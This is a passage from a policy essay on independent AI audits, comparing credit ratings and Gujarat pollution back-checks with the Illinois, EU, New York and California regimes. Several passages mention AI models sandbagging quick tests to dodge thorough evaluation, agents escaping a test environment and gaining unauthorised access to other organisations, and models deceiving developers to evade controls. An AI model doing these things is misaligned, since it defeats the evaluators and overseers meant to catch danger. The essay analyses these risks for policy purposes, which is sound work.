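An issuer may also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the best. This is difficult with ordinary corporate bonds in the United States, because the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, rate nearly all of them from public accounts even if the issuer refuses to pay. It is easier with structured products, which are claims on bundles of mortgages or other loans. The agencies need the issuer's private data to rate these, so an issuer can prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding the data. Ratings of structured products came under the most suspicion in the 2008 financial crisis.

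An AI audit resembles the credit rating of a structured product, because outsiders cannot examine training methods or internal tests unless the developer cooperates. If developers can choose among auditors and keep unfavourable reports private, the public will see the most lenient opinions.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that payment by issuers distorted ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged structured products more accurately than the team responsible for winning business, and that the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

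### More competition, worse ratings

Many American policymakers hoped that more competition would improve ratings, because investors could turn from a careless agency to another. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, the third agency alongside Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under 10% in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how the other two agencies behaved where competition increased a lot and where it increased only a little.

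Ratings became worse as competition grew. The two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. Ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. A company with a low ("speculative") rating was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as one with a high ("investment-grade") rating where Fitch's share was small, but 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was large.

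Figures from companies' accounts predicted defaults as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, so the result does not seem to arise because defaults in those industries were harder to predict anyway. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to industries' profits or their demand for debt. Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation too, since issuers of these bonds could not avoid a rating from the two older agencies.

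Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that gives an honest but unwelcome rating risks losing a fee now to protect its future business, and it has less future business to protect when it shares the market with more rivals. Defaults are also rare and often come years after the rating, so a lenient agency can operate for a long time before anyone can show it was wrong. AI auditors who look for rare disasters would be in much the same position.

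The finding may not apply to every market. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered, and other research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Those analysts make short-term predictions, and the investors who use their advice pay them indirectly. Competition may therefore help when users pay and mistakes become visible quickly. Where the audited company pays and mistakes stay hidden for years, a government that licenses more AI auditors may just give developers more chances to find a lenient one. This problem would largely disappear if someone other than the developer assigned the auditor, and the extra auditors would still add capacity.

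### The American plan to assign raters

In May 2010, the US Senate voted to stop issuers of structured products from choosing which agency gave a product its first rating. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board made up mostly of investors' representatives would have assigned the agency. Issuers would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others elsewhere.

The version that became law that July, as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to study the idea before deciding whether to act. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it did not set up the system, so the plan provides no evidence on whether assigning raters would have worked. It does show that a reform can lapse when a legislature leaves the decision to an agency, even soon after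 a well-known failure.

The reforms that did go through were milder. In 2008, for example, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An agency that has already been paid has less reason to please the issuer on that rating, but it still wants the issuer's future business. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

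### Who could pay for AI audits

AI evaluators depend mainly on philanthropy and on fees from the developers they assess. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list several alternatives in an appendix, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, payment by business customers and mixtures of these. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising, but say that the evidence is too limited to recommend any model. (Brundage's many co-authors include people who work for AI evaluators and for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from some of these options.)

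Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they count only the losses they have agreed to cover. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an audit that halves this chance is worth $500 million to the public but only $5 million to the insurer, which will therefore pay no more than that for it. Insurers also compete for developers' business, and one that demands strict audits may lose customers to one that does not. As with ratings, a run of years without a disaster could make the lenient insurer look sensible.

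Insurers can also refuse to cover AI at all, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly and to buy advanced AI only from companies with explicit cover for AI risks. Such a purchasing rule would give insurers a reason to stay in the market, although insurers, like audit firms, cannot pay more than they own.

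A fund run by a regulator is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Its main weakness is that the regulator may not want bad news, for instance because its government hopes to attract AI companies or relies on their products. Legislators can also cut the fund. Setting a fair fee would be harder than in Gujarat, where about nine in ten plants made textiles and needed similar measurements. A single fee for all AI systems would be too high for simple audits and would encourage auditors to rush difficult ones, so the regulator would need to set several rates or estimate the cost of each audit.

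An industry levy could provide a steadier income. Brundage and colleagues expect that even a small one could pay for many more audits. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million a year, while the UK government's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year. But if an industry association managed the money, developers would still be choosing their own auditors as a group, and the companies that paid the most would probably have the most influence. An independent manager would avoid this, provided the companies could not withhold their contributions.

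Business customers, such as hospitals and banks, want to know whether a product works. But each would rather read results that another customer paid for, just as investors shared photocopied ratings. They also have little reason to pay for information about harm to other people. A hospital might pay to learn how often a model gives wrong doses, but not whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

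Who pays an auditor may matter less than who chooses the auditor and whether the fee depends on the findings. Plants in Gujarat now pay for their audits but do not choose the auditor or negotiate the price. An AI developer could pay for its audits in the same way.

Even if a fund paid assigned auditors, developers would keep some power over them. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in outside assessments voluntarily and have a strong position when negotiating the terms. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may lose access to the next model, even if it has never taken money from the developer. The law would therefore also need to give the assigned auditor a right of access. Regulators would need to firmly enforce the duty to undergo an audit, too. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants submitted no report in a given year, although the regulator could close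 them for it, and under the old rules the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to submit one.

### Can anyone back-check an AI audit?

Pollution is unusually easy to check. The law names the pollutants and sets a limit for each, and auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures. If an auditor's readings repeatedly differed from the back-checkers' by a wide margin in the same direction, the auditor was probably cheating. For a new AI capability, there may be no agreed test or limit, and people may not have thought to look for it yet.

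Back-checks would still work for much of an AI audit. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, confirm that the auditor had interviewed the people named in the report, or plant a known fault and see whether the auditor found it. AI is easier to back-check than pollution in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. The copy would have to include the safety filters and tools around the model, and the back-checker would have to allow for some randomness in the model's answers.

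Unannounced checks would also be useful. Plants in Gujarat knew the date of the auditor's visit and could run cleaner that day, but they did not know when a back-checker would come. The AI equivalent would be to test the product customers use, through ordinary accounts, in case the developer had given the auditor a safer version.

Back-checks reveal only carelessness and dishonesty. Auditors in Gujarat could have measured the pollution correctly if they had wanted to. An AI auditor may work hard, report honestly and still miss a danger because no existing test reveals it. A back-checker using the same tests will miss it too, and their agreement would make people more confident in a wrong answer.

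Pay for accuracy could make this worse. The Gujarat formula defined accuracy as closeness to the back-check. Under that formula, an AI auditor that found a danger with a new method would appear inaccurate if the back-checker used the old one, and would earn less than an auditor that missed the danger. A regulator could limit accuracy pay to tests that others can repeat, and pay a separate fixed fee for exploratory work. When an auditor reported something unexpected, the back-checker would have to try the auditor's method before marking the finding as an error.

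The number of auditors is another difference. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for 473 plants, so random assignment was hard to predict and the researchers could compare firms with one another. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI, and each organisation tends to specialise. Only two or three organisations may be able to test for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. With so few, a developer could cultivate all of them, and a bonus for the more accurate half would mean little.

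Assigning a different auditor every year would waste much of what each one had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. A term of two or three years might suit AI, as long as the developer could not end it early or influence the choice of the next auditor.

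## Mandatory outside assessment in Illinois and the European Union

Illinois, the first American state to require audits of AI developers, has adopted the auditee-pays model. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028 and does not prevent it from changing auditors each year. The European Union also lets developers choose outside evaluators, but the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

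### What Illinois requires

The act, also known as SB 315, applies to "frontier models", AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only developers of these models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year need an audit. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they handle "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only three kinds of incident count: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

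The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these requirements.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on what it finds. These rules do not address the main problem in Gujarat, because a developer can still replace a strict auditor.

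The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show that it is competent, including by having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, so an accounting firm that has contracted with such experts could qualify. This makes auditors easier to find but superficial audits more likely.

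Developers must show auditors all the materials the auditors reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything published under the act. Developers may insist that auditors read these on company premises without taking notes or making copies. The act does not mention running tests on the model, so an auditor that wanted to run them would have to argue that it could not judge compliance without them.

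The auditor's report states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some full reports, though, because the act exempts any that the state holds from freedom of information requests.

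### Small penalties for developers, none for auditors

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the developer's own framework. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalties are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes and $3 million in about half an hour.

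Suppose another week of safety tests would delay a product that earns $20 million a week. A $1 million penalty would not deter the developer from skipping the tests, even if the attorney general were certain to find out. The attorney general might count several violations, and a bad report could drive away customers or make insurance more expensive. But in Gujarat, accurate audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that risked closure, and the Illinois act does not let the state withdraw a model after a bad audit.

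The act does not penalize an auditor for missing a violation, even through carelessness. A client might sue the auditor for breach of contract, and the lead auditor's signature could make it easier to assign blame under other laws. But somebody would have to discover the miss first, and the act does not provide for back-checks. It does protect employees who report violations to the state, so whistleblowers may expose some careless audits. Bova and colleagues' model suggests that this arrangement is unlikely to produce good auditing.

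### Following the framework and finding the danger

As in any paperwork audit, a dangerous model can pass if the developer follows a framework whose tests miss the danger. The act requires the developer to explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, but does not require the auditor to assess whether the method works.

Developers also have a reason to promise little, because breaking their own framework is a violation. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a particular test score.

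Two provisions could widen the audit. The developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so some outsiders may look for unknown dangers, although the developer decides how much they do. The auditor must also check compliance with a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An ambitious auditor could cite this ban to test whether a company's safety claims are true. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that honestly overlooked a danger would probably still comply.

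### New York's bill

A New York bill, the State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), would fix several of these weaknesses. It would require an annual report on whether each large developer had followed its framework. The verifier (the bill's term for the auditor) would also identify places where the framework was too vague to check, and judge whether the developer's redactions were justified and its public statements matched the findings. Officials could inspect the full report, and the verifier would itself publish the summary.

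From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by a state office, which could revoke the accreditation. This would give verifiers something to lose from careless work, which the Illinois act does not. The office would also have to review its rules every year and update them as needed to reflect gaps in verification and new scientific knowledge about catastrophic risks. But developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, and the maximum penalties would be the same as in Illinois.

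The Assembly introduced the bill on 29 July 2026 and referred it to the Committee on Science and Technology. If it does not pass by the end of the year, when the legislative term ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that arise from those models' capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce them (European Parliamentary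 Research Service, 2026).

Developers can meet these duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must find another way to show that they comply. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must appoint qualified, independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk. The developer must give them enough access, computing power and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, the evaluators should be able to test a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, which can show what it might do if the safeguards failed.

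The code allows two exceptions. Under one, a developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The earlier model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on sale before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of its abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. This exception suits cheaper versions of existing models, and a new flagship model should rarely qualify. But a model that deliberately underperformed on the quick tests could also avoid the thorough ones.

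The other exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early but fails to appoint any. It may then proceed without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic because very few people can do the work. But the developer sets the terms of the appointment, so it can influence whether anyone accepts. The AI Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

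The code covers a wider range of risks than the Illinois act. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Developers must also consider risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society that are not on this list.

### When the Commission does the testing

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, under rules set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026. It can demand any access it needs, including the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

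When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any developer, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. Many outside evaluators have worked with developers, so a strict approach to past contracts would exclude many of the people who know most about testing these models.

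If the Commission repeated a random sample of the outside evaluations that developers arranged, its tests would work like the back-checks in Gujarat. However, the regulation allows the Commission to run evaluations but does not require it to run them regularly.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It still needs evidence suggesting that the developer has broken the AI Act, so a newly discovered danger might not be enough on its own.

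Developers can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum penalty for a repeat violation in Illinois. In the earlier example of a $20 million delay, a developer with revenue of $5 billion could face a $150 million fine. The expected fine would exceed the cost of the delay if the chance of paying it was above about 13%.

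### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Two incidents that summer tested those powers. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

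In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, says that the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

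Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question is whether the Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it does not, the Commission may be unable to use its strongest powers during some of the most dangerous stages of development.

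Illinois deals with this stage more directly. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also normally send the state a summary of these risks every three months. But the act's definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 72 hours, leaves out many near misses. Most incidents count only if somebody is killed or injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. A break-in by AI agents that injured nobody might count only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

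### How much confidence the audits could support

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a clean audit report justifies. Auditors mostly trust what the company tells them at the lowest level and try to rule out deliberate deception at the highest. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
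| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside the model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the model's internals, company records, interviews | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
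| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 already feasible and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

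A good auditor in Illinois could read internal records, interview staff and reach a level 2 conclusion about whether the company had followed its own rules. But the act does not require even the basic tests for dangerous abilities that are part of level 1. The audit could not reach level 3, because Brundage and colleagues say that somebody other than the developer must pay at that level. A clean Illinois report could therefore justify moderate confidence that a company kept its promises, but much less confidence that its models were safe.

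The outside evaluations under the European code come closer to measuring danger. They can use the deep access to a model typical of level 2, but an evaluation lasting 20 business days is closer to level 1, and it provides little information about the rest of the company. An evaluation by the Commission could combine access close to level 3 with evaluators whom the developer did not choose. It would still cover only one model, so it would not reveal a more dangerous one that the company had kept secret.

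### When capabilities outgrow the thresholds

Both regimes cover models based on the number of operations used in training. In Illinois, a developer that found a more efficient method could build a model as dangerous as today's strongest with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the act would not apply to it. The $500 million revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a company with less revenue than that could use investors' money to train the world's most capable model without needing an audit. If its revenue passed the threshold in 2028, it would qualify in January 2029 and have until about the end of March to hire an auditor. Until then, it would only have to publish basic facts about its models, report critical incidents and meet a few other duties.

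Illinois can correct these thresholds only by passing another law. From 2029, the emergency management agency must report to legislators every year and recommend any changes it thinks necessary. The act also lets developers follow a federal law instead, if the agency finds that the federal requirements, including those on audits, are at least as strict.

The EU has the opposite problem, because its lower threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that its safety rules would apply to 5–15 companies. But in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Evaluators and officials could then spend much of their time on models that add little risk. The experts pointed out that the Commission can update the threshold, create a quick way for developers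 to contest it, or explore measures based on capabilities.

The code adapts better to new capabilities in the models it covers. A model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors needs an outside evaluation, however efficiently its developer trained it. Tests must use state-of-the-art methods, so the standard can rise without a change to the code's text. Developers must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, which could give officials time to prepare.

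But someone has to read those estimates and act on them. The drafters warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments, and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The drafters also proposed revising the code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

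### Is it worth doing now?

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who championed the Illinois act, said that safeguards should be in place before a preventable catastrophe happens, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and they describe the growing patchwork of state rules that developers must follow.

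The cost of the audits is a weak objection to requiring them. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost the smallest company covered 0.2% of its revenue, and the largest a far smaller share. Auditing ten companies at that price would be worth the money if it lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. If AI turns out to be fairly safe, Illinois's requirement will have wasted little money. But developers could treat the audit as optional, since the maximum penalty for skipping it the first time is about the same as its price.

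The shortage of auditors is more serious. The European code lets a developer go ahead if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, while a developer in Illinois must hire an auditor or break the law. The Illinois developer might therefore settle for a firm that knows a lot about corporate records but little about AI. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and recommend an independent body to set standards for auditors and disqualify bad ones. The New York bill would give a state office part of this role, but Illinois has no equivalent.

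Critics can also object that the Illinois audits start too late. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin in January 2028, 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. At the current pace, AI time horizons would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long. The law also sets no deadline for completing the first audit. Levi and colleagues note that the delay gives developers time to prepare, and suggest they consider a trial audit first. The delay also gives auditors time to hire and train people, which matters if the alternative is a rushed audit by someone unqualified. But Illinois could have required developers to publish their frameworks in 2027. Auditors would then have seen what they had to check, and legislators would have had a year to notice which promises were too vague.

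## Voluntary verification in California and other states

Illinois made audits compulsory without deciding who was qualified to carry them out. California, by contrast, enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that set up ways to designate and register AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The first law is based on an idea called regulatory markets, which would have made hiring one compulsory.

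### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments should make AI companies buy regulation from private firms. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, fill in the details. (Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the developers that such firms would regulate.) The scheme works as follows:

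1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients, monitors them and may fine them.
5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

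Hadfield and Clark wanted to avoid two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements for AI. Industry bodies have the skill to do so, but relying on them lets private companies decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, elected governments would choose the goals and private firms would work out how to meet them.

This division of labour suits a technology that is hard to predict, because methods can change without new legislation. Hadfield and Clark give the example of firms that test whether a model could help people make biological weapons. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its work justifies high confidence that a model resists the best available attempts to misuse it in this way. A group of experts would decide what met this standard and revise its view as models and attacks improved. Several firms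 would also be trying different methods, so one might catch a risk that another missed.

But a developer that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient one, and competition among credit rating agencies made ratings worse. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that missed the government's target would lose its licence. They add that for this threat to be realistic, the government would need the expertise to judge results and might have to limit each regulator's market share so that several could survive.

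The reply is convincing for outcomes that happen often enough to count, such as car accidents, but much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator's clients cause a disaster once in 100 years on average, and a lax regulator's clients once in 20. Over five years, the good regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 77% chance. If the government initially thought a regulator equally likely to be good or lax, five clean years would lower the chance that it was lax only from 50% to 45%. For biological weapons, the experts would therefore have to judge a regulator's methods instead of its results, and a lax regulator that impressed them could keep its licence for a long time.

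### The many versions of SB 813

California's Senate Bill 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists should keep their records, but by late March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced that text with a scheme for AI (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, sponsored the bill. In Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman discussed it as a form of regulatory market that would protect compliant companies from lawsuits. This reward replaced the obligation in Hadfield and Clark's scheme.

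Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would designate private certifiers. If a certified system injured somebody or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that developers would have little reason to do more for safety than their certificate required. It also argued that companies using a certified system would have a reason not to look for its dangers, since knowing about them could make a later accident look intentional, and that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. The committee noted that Fathom thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to be certifiers.

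McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The 1 May 2025 version of the bill offered developers of certified systems a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would start by assuming that the developer had been careful, but the injured person could overcome that assumption with contrary evidence.

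In January 2026, McNerney dropped the presumption as well. A new state commission would now designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By June, the bill also required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for developers that wanted to show they exceeded it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the July amendments, including a clause that would make an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm from AI.

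Amendments on 24 August kept that clause but removed the commission and its standards. They also made clear that no developer has to hire an IVO. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed these changes but still considered the scheme premature. The Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to none.

### One lawsuit under three versions

One of the Judiciary Committee's examples helps show how the reward for an audit changed. A developer gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian.

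Under the March 2025 version, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either company without proving intentional misconduct. The May version protected only the developer, and only until the family produced evidence of carelessness. People who sue for negligence normally have to produce such evidence, so the May version's presumption protected the developer much less than the March version's complete defence. Under the signed law, the court would consider the audit along with everything else.

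An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the developer's choice of auditor. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of causing such an accident and would owe $50 million if it lost in court. Without an audit, the family would win 60% of the time. An easy audit costs $200,000 and does not change the software. A good audit costs $2 million, including repairs, and cuts the chance of an accident to 4%.

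Suppose also that the presumption lowers the family's chance of winning to 45%, whichever audit the developer bought. Under the signed law, the court can ask how thorough the audit was, so the family's chance is 55% after an easy audit and 45% after a good one. The developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Version | No audit | Easy audit | Good audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: complete defence | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
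| May 2025: presumption of care | 3.0 | 2.45 | 2.9 |
| Signed law: audit is evidence | 3.0 | 2.95 | 2.9 |

The good audit is better for society because it prevents $3 million of expected harm and costs $2 million. But under the complete defence, the developer would choose the easy audit, because it no longer pays for accidents and so gains nothing by preventing them. Under the presumption, the developer would also choose the easy audit unless the good one cost less than about $1.55 million. Under the signed law, the good audit is the developer's best option, but it saves the developer only $100,000 compared with having no audit, so the developer might not bother. None of the three versions offered a large reward that depended on the quality of the audit.

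Companies might get most of the small reward in the last row even without SB 813. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards or reasonable safety practices.

### What the signed law requires

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up the scheme. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must:

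- decide what an applicant has to submit, including its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use;
- write criteria for designating IVOs, which must take account of their technical staff, their independence and their ability to assess risk;
- write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example for misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity;
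- review the criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practice change.

It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

The agency can therefore change the criteria without a new law, which was one of the main attractions of regulatory markets. However, much of Hadfield and Clark's scheme is missing. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the government does not set the outcome that IVOs should achieve. The agency decides whether an IVO is competent to assess risk, but not how much risk is acceptable. Developers may pay the IVOs that assess them, at market rates, if the amount does not depend on the result, so a developer can still replace a strict assessor, as in Illinois.

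The signed law also lacks some safeguards from earlier versions. Under a 2025 version, a certifier's designation would have expired after three years. The attorney general could have revoked it sooner if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete, or if a system it had certified caused significant harm. The signed law sets no expiry date and lists neither ground for removal. The agency could probably add these grounds, because the law's list is only a minimum.

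The clause on lawsuits covers audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but the August amendments removed the state's duty to write standards. The agency must consider existing standards when it draws up its criteria, and the working groups are supposed to help identify standards, but it is unclear which of these standards a court would accept. The clause also does not require the auditor to be an IVO, which weakens a developer's reason to pay for one.

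### A register of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors' conduct. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

An auditor may not assess a system that it helped to design or run. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the developer in whatever the audit covers. People working on an audit may not look for a job with the client until they have finished. An earlier version would have made them wait another 12 months before taking such a job. The final law has no such waiting period, so someone could sign a lenient report and apply for a job with the client immediately afterward.

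Auditors must state in each report what they could not assess, including any important gaps in their access. This should make a clean report easier to interpret. They must keep the evidence for their findings for ten years. This would help someone repeat their work, although the law does not provide for such back-checks. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

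An auditor must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, but the law does not require it to pass a test to register. Registered auditors may also have little work. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the state had not enacted any law requiring an independent AI audit, despite many attempts. Business groups opposing AB 1405 had complained that the field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for audits and auditors. The register and the IVO scheme could help legislators answer part of that complaint when they next consider a mandate.

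### A pilot in Connecticut and a study in Virginia

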